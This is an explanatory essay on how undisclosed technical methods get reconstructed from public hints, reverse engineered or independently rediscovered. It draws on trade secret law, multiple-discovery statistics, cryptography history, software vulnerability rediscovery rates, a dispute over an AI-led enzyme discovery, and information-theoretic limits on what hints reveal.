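# Reverse engineering and independent rediscovery of undisclosed technical methods: how much a few public hints reveal

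## Hidden methods, and the ways others come to have them

People who reach a technical result first often announce it but keep the method secret. Manufacturers do this with production processes, governments have done it with weapons, and AI companies do it with their training methods. An *undisclosed method* is a way of getting a technical result that its holder has not published, even if the result itself is well known. Outsiders who want the method usually have some hints to work from, including the announcement and perhaps a product they can buy or a remark an engineer made at a conference. How much they can work out from these hints depends a good deal on what they are missing.

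In an invented example, a small chocolate maker announces a bar that stays solid on a car dashboard in July. It makes the bar by cooling liquid chocolate in four steps, so that the fat sets in an unusual crystal form with a higher melting point. A larger rival wants to sell the same bar.

The rival may lack the idea, which can be stated in one sentence: change the cooling and leave the ingredients alone. Or its chemists may have the idea but lack the detailed recipe, meaning the four temperatures, the minutes at each and how hard to stir. Or they may have the recipe but lack the skill and resources to carry it out. That takes cooling equipment accurate to half a degree, money for months of spoiled batches, and a confectioner who can see from the surface that a batch is about to go wrong. The confectioner's eye is an example of *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that written descriptions do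 not convey. Having one of these does not imply having the others. A chemistry student could have the idea but no factory, while the rival has an excellent factory but, without the idea, has spent two years testing new fats.

### Five routes to the method

The rival can come to have the method in five ways.

1. Independent rediscovery with no hint. *Independent rediscovery* means reaching the same method without access to the first holder's work. Here a chemist at the rival company comes upon staged cooling without ever having heard of the bar.
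2. Reconstruction from hints. A *hint* is a public fact that narrows the search for an undisclosed method without stating the method. The rival's chemists read the announcement, collect whatever else is public, and experiment with the possibilities that remain.
3. *Reverse engineering*, which is inferring a method by studying or testing the finished product. The chemists buy a bar, identify the crystal form, and work out what sort of cooling could have produced it.
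4. A *leak*, the transfer of the method itself by spying, theft, a departing employee or unauthorised disclosure.
5. Later publication. The chocolate maker patents the process or describes it in a journal, and the rival reads it.

(Companies also sell each other methods under licence, but then nobody has to work anything out.)

American trade secret law makes much the same distinctions. In *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974), the US Supreme Court explained that the law does not protect a holder against independent invention, accidental disclosure or reverse engineering, which it described as "starting with the known product and working backward to divine the process". Congress wrote a similar distinction into statute in 2016. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) counts theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy as "improper means" of getting a trade secret,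 but excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. A patent gives the inventor a period of exclusive use, 17 years at the time of *Kewanee*, in return for publishing a description full enough for a skilled person to make the invention.

Courts judge people by how they actually learned a secret. According to *1136. Defenses*, a page from an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual, a defendant cannot defeat a prosecution by arguing that reverse engineering could have revealed the secret. Historians of technology need to apply the same standard. They can fairly easily show afterwards that a rival could have worked out a method from public facts, but to show that it did, they need a record of what its people knew and when.

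There is some evidence on which routes companies find useful. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, surveyed 650 research executives across 130 lines of business. They asked the executives to rate ways of learning about a competitor's new technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The average ratings were these:

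| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research and development | 4.76 | 5.00 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.58 | 4.62 |
| Reverse engineering the product | 4.07 | 4.83 |
| Publications or technical meetings | 4.07 | 4.07 |
| Hiring the innovator's research staff | 4.02 | 4.08 |
| Patent documents | 3.88 | 4.01 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.64 | 3.64 |

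These scores are opinions about typical experience in an industry, and most of the gaps are small. Reverse engineering scores higher for products than for processes, as one would expect, because a company that sells a bar gives buyers the bar but not the cooling room. The score for "independent" research in the top line probably reflects mostly reconstruction from hints rather than rediscovery without them, because an executive who sets out to learn a rival's technology already knows that the rival has it.

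In real cases, these routes overlap. Executives who rated hiring as effective also tended to rate conversations and technical meetings highly, presumably because the same engineers change jobs, talk and attend conferences. The facts in *Kewanee* show how hard the routes are to separate. Harshaw Chemical began research in 1949 on a synthetic crystal for detecting radiation, and could make one less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody else had done. Former Harshaw employees then founded or joined a competitor, Bicron, which started in August 1969 and had its own 17-inch crystal by April 1970. The trial court barred the former employees from using or disclosing 20 of the 40 trade secrets that Harshaw claimed.

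Besides those 20 secrets, the former employees knew that a 17-inch crystal was possible, had experience of the work, and presumably remembered many things that had failed. The difference between eight months and 17 years therefore can't be credited to the secrets alone. People who leak a method can pass on the idea, the recipe and the skill all at once. The Supreme Court noted that theft and breach of confidence are "not easily susceptible of discovery or proof", so some apparent rediscoveries may be leaks that nobody noticed.

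### Kinds of hint

Hints differ in what they allow a searcher to rule out.

- A *feasibility hint* is the bare knowledge that someone has achieved the result. The chocolate maker's announcement is one. It contains nothing about cooling, but it removes the worry that heat-proof chocolate might be impossible, and a manager can approve a budget on the strength of it. The Supreme Court made the same point about secret inventions in public use: competitors may make an extra effort to find a solution "thus known to be possible".
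- A *direction hint* is a fact about which kind of approach the holder used. The chocolate maker's sales director tells a newspaper that the ingredients are the same as ever, and the rival can stop testing fats.
- Performance figures are the numbers a holder publishes to impress customers. If the bar holds its shape up to 45 degrees Celsius, a chemist can compare that figure with the melting points of various crystal forms and cross most of them out.
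- Named components are parts, materials or tools that the holder is known to use. A supplier boasts of having sold the chocolate maker four cooling tunnels.
- A *confirming hint* tells a searcher which of the ideas already in hand is right. Suppose the rival's chemists are torn between a coating, a new fat and staged cooling, and then read that the chocolate maker's refrigeration bill has doubled. To someone with no ideas this would be trivia.
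- A telling silence is a gap where there used to be information. The factory tour once took in every room, and since the spring it has skipped the cooling room.

The same fact can belong under several of these headings, depending on who hears it. The mention of four cooling tunnels counts as a named component for a newcomer, but as a confirming hint for a team that already suspects the cooling. So nobody can judge a hint's value from its wording without knowing what the searcher has already thought of and tried. Hints can also mislead, since perhaps the tour skips the cooling room only because of a new hygiene rule. Silences are the most likely to mislead, because people stop talking about things for many reasons.

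Holders of undisclosed methods treat even apparently general facts as hints. A recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that it was hard even to describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing sensitive information. One would expect this difficulty if the topic of a withheld fact can itself hint at which direction to pursue. The redactions reflect Anthropic's guess about what rivals lack, and don't prove that the facts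 would have helped anyone.

### Ideas and data in Bostrom's typology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known attempt to classify dangerous knowledge by the form it takes. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Most undisclosed methods are harmless, but information about them spreads in the same ways.

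Bostrom's most useful distinction is between a *data hazard*, where the risk comes from specific data such as a blueprint, and an *idea hazard*, where a general idea is enough to create the risk. He argued that an idea may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer" needs, since that person can work out the details.

An idea reveals most to people who already have the skill and resources to use it. To the rival with the excellent factory, "change the cooling" may be nearly as useful as the full recipe, because its staff can find the four temperatures by trial, whereas a home cook can do nothing with it. Guarding the recipe while talking freely about the idea therefore protects a holder against weak competitors, but much less against strong ones.

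Bostrom's typology covers several of the hints above. He put feasibility hints next to idea hazards, and wrote that merely showing something is possible can raise the chance that someone else will try to repeat it and succeed. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public, because a searcher with countless options benefits from any pointer to the promising ones. The rival might have owned a textbook describing staged cooling for 30 years and not read it until the sales director spoke to the newspaper. Bostrom also warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable, which is how a telling silence works. His *template hazard* covers implicit information, such as processes and organisational structures that a competitor can imitate, and is the kind closest to tacit knowledge. His two remaining kinds,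 which concern what a message reveals about its sender and the feelings that vivid wording stirs up, matter less for rebuilding a method.

Bostrom's typology lists the ways information can do harm, but he deliberately left aside how common or serious each one is. A reader can accept all his categories and still not know whether a given direction hint saves a rival a week or ten years.

### Some words from machine learning

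Many recent undisclosed methods come from machine learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, notes that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most of the advanced systems, partly because companies protect trade secrets. A *model* is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer, and has usually learned to do so from examples. What it has learned is in its *weights*. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on whether developers should release weights, describes them as the numerical parameters that define the model's behaviour. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to set the weights, and it requires large numbers of specialised chips. In *reinforcement learning*, developers arrange for good outputs to earn a positive score and bad ones a negative score, and the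 training process adjusts the weights accordingly. Many customers use a model only through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers without giving them access to the weights. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is *open-weight*. *Distillation* is training one AI model on the outputs of another, and it can pass on abilities even when the original model's weights are secret. In the chocolate example, the training procedure corresponds to the cooling schedule and the weights to the bar. API customers are like people who can taste the bar in the shop but can't take any of it to a laboratory.

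### What can be measured

*Lead time* is the interval between the first success and the first success by someone else, and it can be measured in at least some cases. If the chocolate maker had its bar in March 2020 and the rival had one in September 2021, the lead time was 18 months. The date of the first success is often secret too, so people count from the announcement, which makes the lead look shorter than it was.

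The other measurement is the share of the improvement that the outsiders recovered. Suppose ordinary chocolate holds its shape up to 33 degrees, the original bar up to 45, and the rival's copy up to 41. The rival has recovered 8 of the 12 degrees gained, or two thirds. Dividing 41 by 45 would give 91% instead, so it is worth checking which baseline a published percentage uses.

Neither number is proof that the rival found the same method. *Replication* means reproducing a result, by the same method or another, and the rival may have got its 41 degrees from a new fat. As a real example, *Beyond the Binary* puts the time that open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at "only a few months". That is a lead time for capabilities, and we can't tell from it whether the developers who caught up used their own ideas, hints, distillation or newly hired staff.

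A bigger problem is that failed reconstructions rarely leave a record. A company that spends a year on heat-proof chocolate and gives up has no reason to tell anyone, and a laboratory that cannot match a famous result may keep quiet for fear of being blamed. If 40 companies tried and two succeeded within 18 months, the history books would record only the two quick successes. A collection of known cases will therefore tend to overstate how much hints help. Some rivals also succeed in secret, which makes the lead time look longer than it was, but this opposite error is probably smaller.

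Another part of the survey by Levin and colleagues may come closest to a count of failures. They asked how long a competitor needs to duplicate an innovation and allowed the answer that timely duplication is not possible. For a major new process without a patent, the median answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 industries and "not possible" in four. For a major process with a patent, it was "not possible" in seven, though a patent can stop even a competitor who understands the method. These figures suggest that few industries have secrets that hold indefinitely. They are weak evidence of how often single attempts fail, because an industry in which a third of all attempts failed could still have a median answer of one to three years.

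## Independent rediscovery: how common it is and how it is told from copying

Suppose the rival brings out its own heat-proof chocolate a year after the sales director's remark to the newspaper. The remark may have helped, or the rival's chemists may have been about to find staged cooling anyway. To judge how much hints help, one needs to know how often people find the same method without them.

### Lists of multiple discoveries

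In their 1922 paper *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, most of them within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 examples. Merton (1963) also pointed out that people had repeatedly noticed the phenomenon, including "Marxists and anti-Marxists".

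Such lists show that multiple discovery isn't rare, but *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* notes that they don't give a rate. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton did not count discoveries that only one person made.

Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal case and that single discoveries need explaining. In his words, "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Part of his reasoning was that publication stops other people from finding a result independently. A chemist who is three months from an answer reads it in a journal and drops the work, so the near-discovery goes unrecorded. When a result stays hidden, others keep working, and historians can see whether they find it. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, who died leaving many unpublished discoveries that other people made again. Cavendish's notes on electricity,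 which James Clerk Maxwell published in 1879, contained versions of the laws now named after Coulomb and Ohm.

The words "in principle" make Merton's claim hard to test, though. If only one person has ever made a discovery, Merton could always answer that somebody else would have made it later.

Rediscovery of methods also looks more common than it is when loosely similar discoveries are counted as the same. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that many of Ogburn and Thomas's pairs were alike only in general terms. The integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959, is a good example of a loose match. Both had the idea of making a whole circuit from one piece of semiconductor. But Kilby joined the parts of his early circuits with fine wires attached by hand, while Noyce laid metal connections over an insulating layer on the chip, which suited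 mass production far better. A manufacturer who knew only Kilby's method would still have lacked the one that the industry went on to use.

### The Poisson model

A simple model can turn the lists into an estimated rate. In one example, 100 methods are within reach at a given time, and many searchers each have a small chance of finding any one of them. If the searchers make 100 discoveries in all, the average is one per method, but chance spreads them unevenly, in a pattern described by the *Poisson distribution*. If the average number of discoveries per method is λ, the share of methods found exactly *k* times is λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × ... × k.

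With an average of one, about 37 of the 100 methods go unfound. Searchers find another 37 once, 18 twice, six three times and two more often than that. They therefore find 63 methods, and 26 of those 63 more than once (about 42%, before rounding). Other averages give these results:

| Average discoveries per method | Methods found at least once | Share of found methods that are found more than once |
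|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 23% |
| 1 | 63% | 42% |
| 2 | 86% | 69% |

The middle column gives the chance that someone else has also found a company's secret method. The company's own success doesn't change the odds for the other searchers, so with an average of one discoverer per method, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it too. This is higher than 42% because it counts discoverers rather than methods, so a method with four discoverers counts four times instead of once.

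As Kelly (2010) recounts, the psychologist Dean Simonton tested the idea on Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue. Lists of multiples leave out discoveries made by only one person or by nobody, so Simonton could fit only the proportions among doubles, triples and so on. Poisson distributions with averages near one fit this and other lists fairly closely. Merton's list, for example, has 179 discoveries with two discoverers, 51 with three and 17 with four. Given the 179 doubles, a Poisson distribution with an average of one predicts 60 triples and 15 quadruples. It does worse for discoveries with six or more discoverers, predicting fewer than one when Merton's list has at least eight.

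One likely reason is that the model treats all methods as equally hard to find. Suppose instead that half of them are hard, with an average of 0.2 discoveries each, and half are easy, with an average of 1.8. The overall average is still one, but searchers find only 51% of the methods, and 55% of those more than once. The chance that someone else also finds a company's method is 18% if the method is hard and 83% if it is easy. A company can't tell from an average taken from history books which kind it has.

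The model also assumes that one discovery doesn't affect the chance of another. This is false in open science, because researchers hear about each other's results. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner therefore proposed a model in 1983 in which each discovery makes the next less likely. Simonton (1986), in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance*, analysed their model and defended the simpler one. The simpler model is more plausible for undisclosed methods than for published science, since outsiders who don't know about the first success have no reason to stop.

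### Two secret discoveries in cryptography

Secret government work comes close to testing this, and the best-documented case is *public-key cryptography*, which lets people send each other secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed it in 1976. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reported that in December 1997 GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, released a paper by its employee James Ellis showing that the agency had thought of the idea first.

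In the 1960s the armed forces had trouble managing vast quantities of secret keys. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including Ellis, thought it obvious that secure communication needed some prior secret, so there was "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible". Then Ellis came across an October 1944 report from Bell Telephone Laboratories, in which an unknown author suggested that the recipient of a telephone call could add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper couldn't subtract the noise without knowing what it was. The scheme was impractical, but it was a counterexample to this belief, and it suggested having the recipient take part in the encryption.

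The Bell report was not public, but it gave Ellis, the first discoverer of public-key cryptography, the same help that a feasibility hint and a direction hint give an outsider. Once Ellis had asked whether ordinary encryption could work in the same way, he took only a few minutes to prove that it could in theory. His proof, which he wrote up in January 1970, used look-up tables far too large to build. Ellis was weak in number theory and left the search for a practical version to others.

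Clifford Cocks found a public-key encryption method in 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power N, and sends the remainder after dividing by N. Reversing this is easy for someone who knows the two primes, but finding the primes from N is very hard if they are large. With the tiny primes 3 and 5, N is 15 and the message 2 becomes 8, because 2^15 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. The recipient uses the primes to work out that the reverse power is 7, then recovers the message 2 as the remainder when 8^7 is divided by 15.

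Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published essentially the same method in 1977, now known as RSA. The dates of the written reports line up as follows:

| Step | At GCHQ, in secret | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy without a shared key is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| Encryption with the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
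| Agreeing on a key by exchanging powers of a number | Malcolm Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| Encryption based on the knapsack problem | none | Ralph Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 |

The GCHQ and public discoveries clearly match. Cocks's method is the special case of RSA in which the encrypting power equals N, and Williamson's differs from Diffie and Hellman's only in that they required a certain number to be prime. The differences also support independence. The two groups found the practical schemes in opposite orders, and Ellis acknowledged that GCHQ had not anticipated the knapsack scheme, which later proved weak.

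The evidence that GCHQ was first is stronger for RSA than for key agreement. Cocks's report is more than three years older than RSA. Williamson's report on key agreement is only three months older than Diffie and Hellman's, and the claim that he had the idea much earlier depends on Ellis's recollection. The dates also come from GCHQ, which benefits from them. A note introducing Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999) mentions doubts that the security researcher Ross Anderson raised about the claims. GCHQ has since published two of Ellis's 1970 papers, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. The wartime Bell work also came to public attention, and Schneier (2013), in *Project C-43*, wrote that it explained what Ellis had been alluding to. This supports Ellis's account of where the idea came from but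 does not bear on Williamson's dates.

The other case, which took longer, is *differential cryptanalysis*, a way of attacking ciphers by studying how a known difference between two messages carries through the encryption. Coppersmith (1994), who was on the IBM team that designed DES, recorded in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that IBM knew the technique by 1974, during the design work, and that the team chose the cipher's internal tables to resist it. DES became a US national standard in 1977. IBM published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, because it had concluded, after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), that the reasons would reveal the technique. Many outsiders suspected that the silence hid a deliberate weakness.

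Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating differential cryptanalysis in 1988, 14 years after IBM had it. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES at a 1989 meeting without explaining how it worked, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published the method, using it on a different cipher. Biham and Shamir published their own papers soon after. Murphy may have found the method independently, or knowing of Shamir's demonstration may have helped him. Coppersmith's dates don't show which. According to the journalist Steven Levy, IBM had found the technique by itself and the NSA apparently knew it already, so people may have discovered it three or four times.

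This is a less clear example of rediscovery without hints than public-key cryptography, because DES was public and its tables contained traces of the secret. Outsiders had even worked out several design rules by reverse engineering. But although the traces were available from the start, nobody published the technique for more than a decade.

Ellis explained that agencies normally release secrets like these only once further secrecy has no benefit, and one common reason is that outsiders have found the same thing. If GCHQ has a method from 1973 that nobody else has found, it is probably still secret, so these two cases don't show that outsiders always catch up with secret agencies eventually.

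### How often people find the same software flaw

Security researchers can measure rediscovery in a way that historians can't, because they have records of the flaws that only one person reported. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's owner did not intend. People can find vulnerabilities independently and keep them secret, as they can with methods, but it is usually much easier to tell whether two people have found the same vulnerability than whether they have found the same method.

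Two studies from 2017 found different rates of independent rediscovery for software flaws. One of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report by Ablon and Bogart, examined more than 200 flaws that a private research group had found and kept to itself between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the group's stock in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over all 14 years.

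*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined reports of serious flaws in four pieces of software and counted the flaws that at least two different parties had reported. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798 flaws), 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android (77 of 352). OpenSSL, an encryption library, had only two duplicates among 57 flaws. An earlier version gave somewhat higher rates for the two browsers, which the researchers corrected after realising that some of the Chrome "duplicates" came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

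The studies got different results mainly because they counted different things. Ablon and Bogart counted secret flaws that became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that their figures would leave out a foreign intelligence service that had found one of the group's flaws and kept quiet. hboeck went further and argued that nobody could know the true collision rate without seeing every secret flaw that everyone had found. This seems a fair criticism of the phrase "discovered by others", but the data can still show how often this group's secrets got out. Herr and colleagues counted any second report to the software's maker, but only until the maker published a fix, since after that people have little reason to report. Their count also misses anyone who found a flaw and didn't report it.

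The searchers and the flaws differed too. The private group wanted flaws useful for breaking into systems, and may have looked in different places and used different techniques than people who report flaws for a reward.

Part of the gap also comes from the studies' different denominators. Ablon and Bogart's 5.76% is a share of the whole stock, including old flaws that had already survived for years. When they followed 127 flaws from the day the group found them, a quarter had become public within about a year and a half. For newly found flaws, the two studies' results are much closer than their headline figures.

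Under the Poisson model, a rate of 12.7% corresponds to an average of about 0.27 finders per flaw, well below the average of around one that Simonton got from the history of science. The comparison is rough, because the flaws had only weeks or months to be found by someone else, while historical discoveries had years.

Independent rediscovery appears to have become much more common in 2026, as more people began using AI to look for flaws. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer who sees reports to the Linux kernel's security list, as saying that duplicate reports now arrive daily, which had "never happened before". In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Greg KH (2026) described different groups reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix, and Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security flaws in Samba, a widely used file-sharing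 program, are reported more than once. Bagnall's figure is a developer's impression, not a count. Linux developers have already acted on their own impressions. In their *Security bugs* guidelines, they tell people to treat any flaw found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, often on the same day.

Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* describes researchers running the same AI tools against the same code. They don't copy from each other, but if one finds a flaw, the others probably will too, so their discoveries aren't independent in the sense the Poisson model requires. The same could happen with undisclosed methods if competing laboratories give similar problems to similar models. Those methods would then stay secret for less time than the older figures suggest.

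### Telling rediscovery from copying

Someone who suspects copying usually has two similar results and a plausible story. The similarity is more or less suspicious depending on how often it would arise without copying. Where independent rediscovery is common, a rival having the same method is weak evidence of copying, and investigators need more specific evidence.

Dated records are the most direct evidence of independent rediscovery. Laboratory notebooks, internal reports and drafts can show that a person had the method before any contact with the other holder. Records of failed attempts are useful too, because people who work something out for themselves usually get it wrong first.

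Similarities are stronger evidence of copying when nothing about the task requires them. If only one crystal form of chocolate stays solid in the heat, any two heat-proof bars will share it, whether or not one was copied. The same misprint in two recipes is better evidence. The computing pioneer Charles Babbage used this reasoning in 1827, after finding the same six errors in many tables of logarithms, including one printed in China. The tables evidently all went back to one that Adriaan Vlacq had published in the Netherlands two centuries earlier.

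Investigators also ask whether the second finder had access to the first holder's work, and whether any staff moved between the two. Copying requires access, but access alone isn't proof, since an engineer can change jobs and still solve a problem afresh. Access is especially hard to rule out when it comes through ordinary use of a product, as in the allegations that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its AI models on the outputs of OpenAI's. Public hints can also influence a later find without any copying. Herr and colleagues noted that when well-known researchers publish several flaws in one program, others learn where to look, so later finds there aren't strictly independent.

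Timing is a weaker test of copying than it used to be. In 2017, Herr and colleagues reasonably thought that when two reports arrived almost together, the finders had probably communicated or known of each other's work. With AI tools, people who have never been in touch now report the same thing on the same day.

Patent lawsuits give some idea of how often similar inventions come from copying. *Copying in Patent Law* (Cotropia and Lemley, 2009) found that only about 11% of sampled complaints alleged that the defendant had copied, and that courts found copying in less than 2% of cases. Drug cases were the exception, because makers of generic drugs copy openly. A patent holder can win without proving copying, but has good reason to allege it when possible, because a judge can award up to triple damages for wilful infringement. The low figure therefore suggests that most defendants developed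 their products themselves. However, they may have had hints, and a patent can be broad enough to cover quite different methods.

Lemley argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that nearly every significant invention came from two or more teams working independently at about the same time. This fits Merton's view, but significant inventions tend to solve problems that many people were already working on. Far fewer people may be looking for an obscure improvement to a factory process.

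Under *Kewanee* and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, someone in the US who independently discovers a method that another person kept as a trade secret may use it freely. But if the first discoverer patented the method, the second infringes the patent by using it, even without having heard of it. In *Kewanee*, the Supreme Court relied on Merton to explain that trade secrets do little harm to progress because, if one person had not made a discovery, others probably would have, and fairly soon.

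A 2026 dispute shows how hard it can be to tell rediscovery from copying when an AI system makes the discovery. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

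Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). If so, the Copenhagen team's conversations could not have reached the agents by either route. But a biologist who had picked up a hint elsewhere could still have steered the agents towards the right family of enzymes, which Mestre thought more likely. The similarity of the findings can't show whether the discovery was independent, because the enzymes exist in nature and two good searches could find the same ones. The instructions that people gave the agents would be better evidence, along with a record of what those people knew about the Copenhagen work when they wrote them.

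## How much a hint shortens a search

A hint can make a search much shorter, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much. Suppose the rival's chemists have listed 1,024 possible ways to make heat-proof chocolate. They know that exactly one works, they have no reason to prefer any of them, and each test takes two weeks.

### Ruling out candidates

A team that works through the list needs about 512 tests on average, which take almost 20 years. A hint that rules out half the list halves this time. Information theorists call each halving a *bit*, so a hint worth 6 bits halves the list six times and leaves 16 candidates. The team then needs 8.5 tests on average, or 17 weeks.

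| Value of the hint | Candidates left | Average time to find the method |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 1,024 | 19.6 years |
| 1 bit | 512 | 9.8 years |
| 3 bits | 128 | 2.5 years |
| 6 bits | 16 | 17 weeks |
| 9 bits | 2 | 3 weeks |
| 10 bits | 1 | 2 weeks |

The first bit saves almost ten years and the tenth saves one week. Hints can still do harm when a rival is close. A two-bit hint saves a newcomer nearly 15 years but leaves almost five years of work. The same hint saves a team with 16 candidates only 12 weeks, but leaves it about five weeks from the answer.

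Suppose 960 of the 1,024 candidates involve new ingredients. The sales director's remark that the ingredients have not changed then leaves 64 candidates, so it provides 4 bits of information, but none to chemists who have already stopped considering new ingredients.

### A limit on what a hint can do

A hint that can take at most 2^b different forms can, on average, multiply the chance of finding the method within a fixed number of guesses by at most 2^b. A yes-or-no answer has two forms, so b is 1 and the hint can at most double that chance on average.

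This is true because a searcher without the hint could pick one of the 2^b forms at random and search as if it were the real hint. The pick will be right with probability 1/2^b. If a search with the real hint succeeds with probability p, this searcher succeeds with probability at least p/2^b, and the best search without a hint must do at least as well.

The argument works even if some candidates are more likely than others. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008) proved the single-guess version in *Fuzzy Extractors* to find out how much a public "helper" text could reveal about a secret key made from a fingerprint. They measured secrecy by *min-entropy*, which is −log₂ of the chance that the best single guess is right. The list of 1,024 equally likely candidates has a min-entropy of 10 bits, and a hint with at most 2^b possible forms lowers that by at most b bits on average.

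Arikan (1996), in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding*, studied people who guess one candidate at a time with the help of side information. If there are M candidates x, the hint is y, and P(x, y) is the probability of the two together, the average number of guesses is at least

(1 / (1 + ln M)) × Σ_y (Σ_x √P(x, y))²

For the chocolate list, the formula gives an average of at least 129 guesses without a hint, and at least two with a hint that splits the list evenly into 64 groups. The true averages are 512.5 and 8.5, so the limit is loose, but it falls by the factor of 64 expected from 6 bits.

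These limits are averages over everything the holder might have said, and a particular answer can reveal far more. Suppose a journalist asks the sales director whether the ingredients have changed, and the rival has time for 64 tests. Without an answer, the rival's chance of success is 6.25%. Averaged over both possible answers, that chance doubles to 12.5%. But if the answer is no, only 64 candidates are left and the rival is certain to succeed. That answer narrows the list so much because it had only a one in 16 chance of being given. A company can use the average when it decides whether to take questions, but once it has answered, the rival's chance depends on which answer the company gave.

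### Reasons to keep going

So far the chemists have known that one of their candidates works. Before the announcement, they might have thought it only 20% likely. If half the candidates then fail, their confidence falls to

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11%

Chemists who have seen the bar are still 100% sure that a method exists, however many tests have failed.

Falling confidence isn't always a reason to stop. With a finite list of equally good candidates, the doubters' next test is slightly more likely to succeed than their first was (1 in 4,608 instead of 1 in 5,120), because fewer candidates are left. But in much research nobody has a complete list. Suppose instead that, if a method exists, each year of work has a 50% chance of finding it. The doubters' chance of success in the coming year is then 10% at the start, 5.6% after one failed year and 2.9% after two. For chemists who know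 that a method exists, it is 50% every year. A manager who pays for research only while the coming year offers at least a 5% chance would stop funding the doubters after two failed years, but would never stop funding the chemists who know.

Economists have found something similar in models of competing companies. In *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997), companies don't know how hard an innovation is to achieve. As time passes without success, they become more pessimistic, spend less on research and may drop out.

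People also behave roughly this way in experiments. In *Giving up problem solving*, Payne and Duggan (2011) told people how likely a puzzle about measuring water with jars was to have a solution, then gave them only unsolvable ones. People worked longer when they thought a solution was more likely.

There is also evidence that people are slow to give up even without encouragement. In the five experiments of *Conditions under which college students cease learning*, few students quit an unsolvable problem, although they were making no progress. In *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues tested 3,632 people on a task with a known best strategy and found that they tended to stay too long with poor options. If searchers persist too long anyway, a feasibility hint makes less difference. I expect this persistence to matter less in companies, where the person who cancels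 a project is often not the one absorbed in it.

Knowing that an answer exists can even make people give up sooner if they expect to be told what it is. Risko, Huh and colleagues found this with students solving anagrams in *On the prospect of knowing* (2017). A rival that expects the chocolate maker to publish a patent next year may wait for it.

### Dantzig's homework

The mathematician George Dantzig is the best-known example of someone helped by believing that a problem had a solution. He recalled in Albers and Reid (1986), *An Interview with George B. Dantzig*, that in his first year at Berkeley he arrived late to a class given by the statistician Jerzy Neyman and copied two problems from the blackboard, assuming they were homework. They were two famous unsolved problems in statistics. A few days later he apologised for taking so long, since the problems "seemed to be a little harder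 to do than usual". About six weeks after that, Neyman woke him early on a Sunday, excited to publish one of the solutions.

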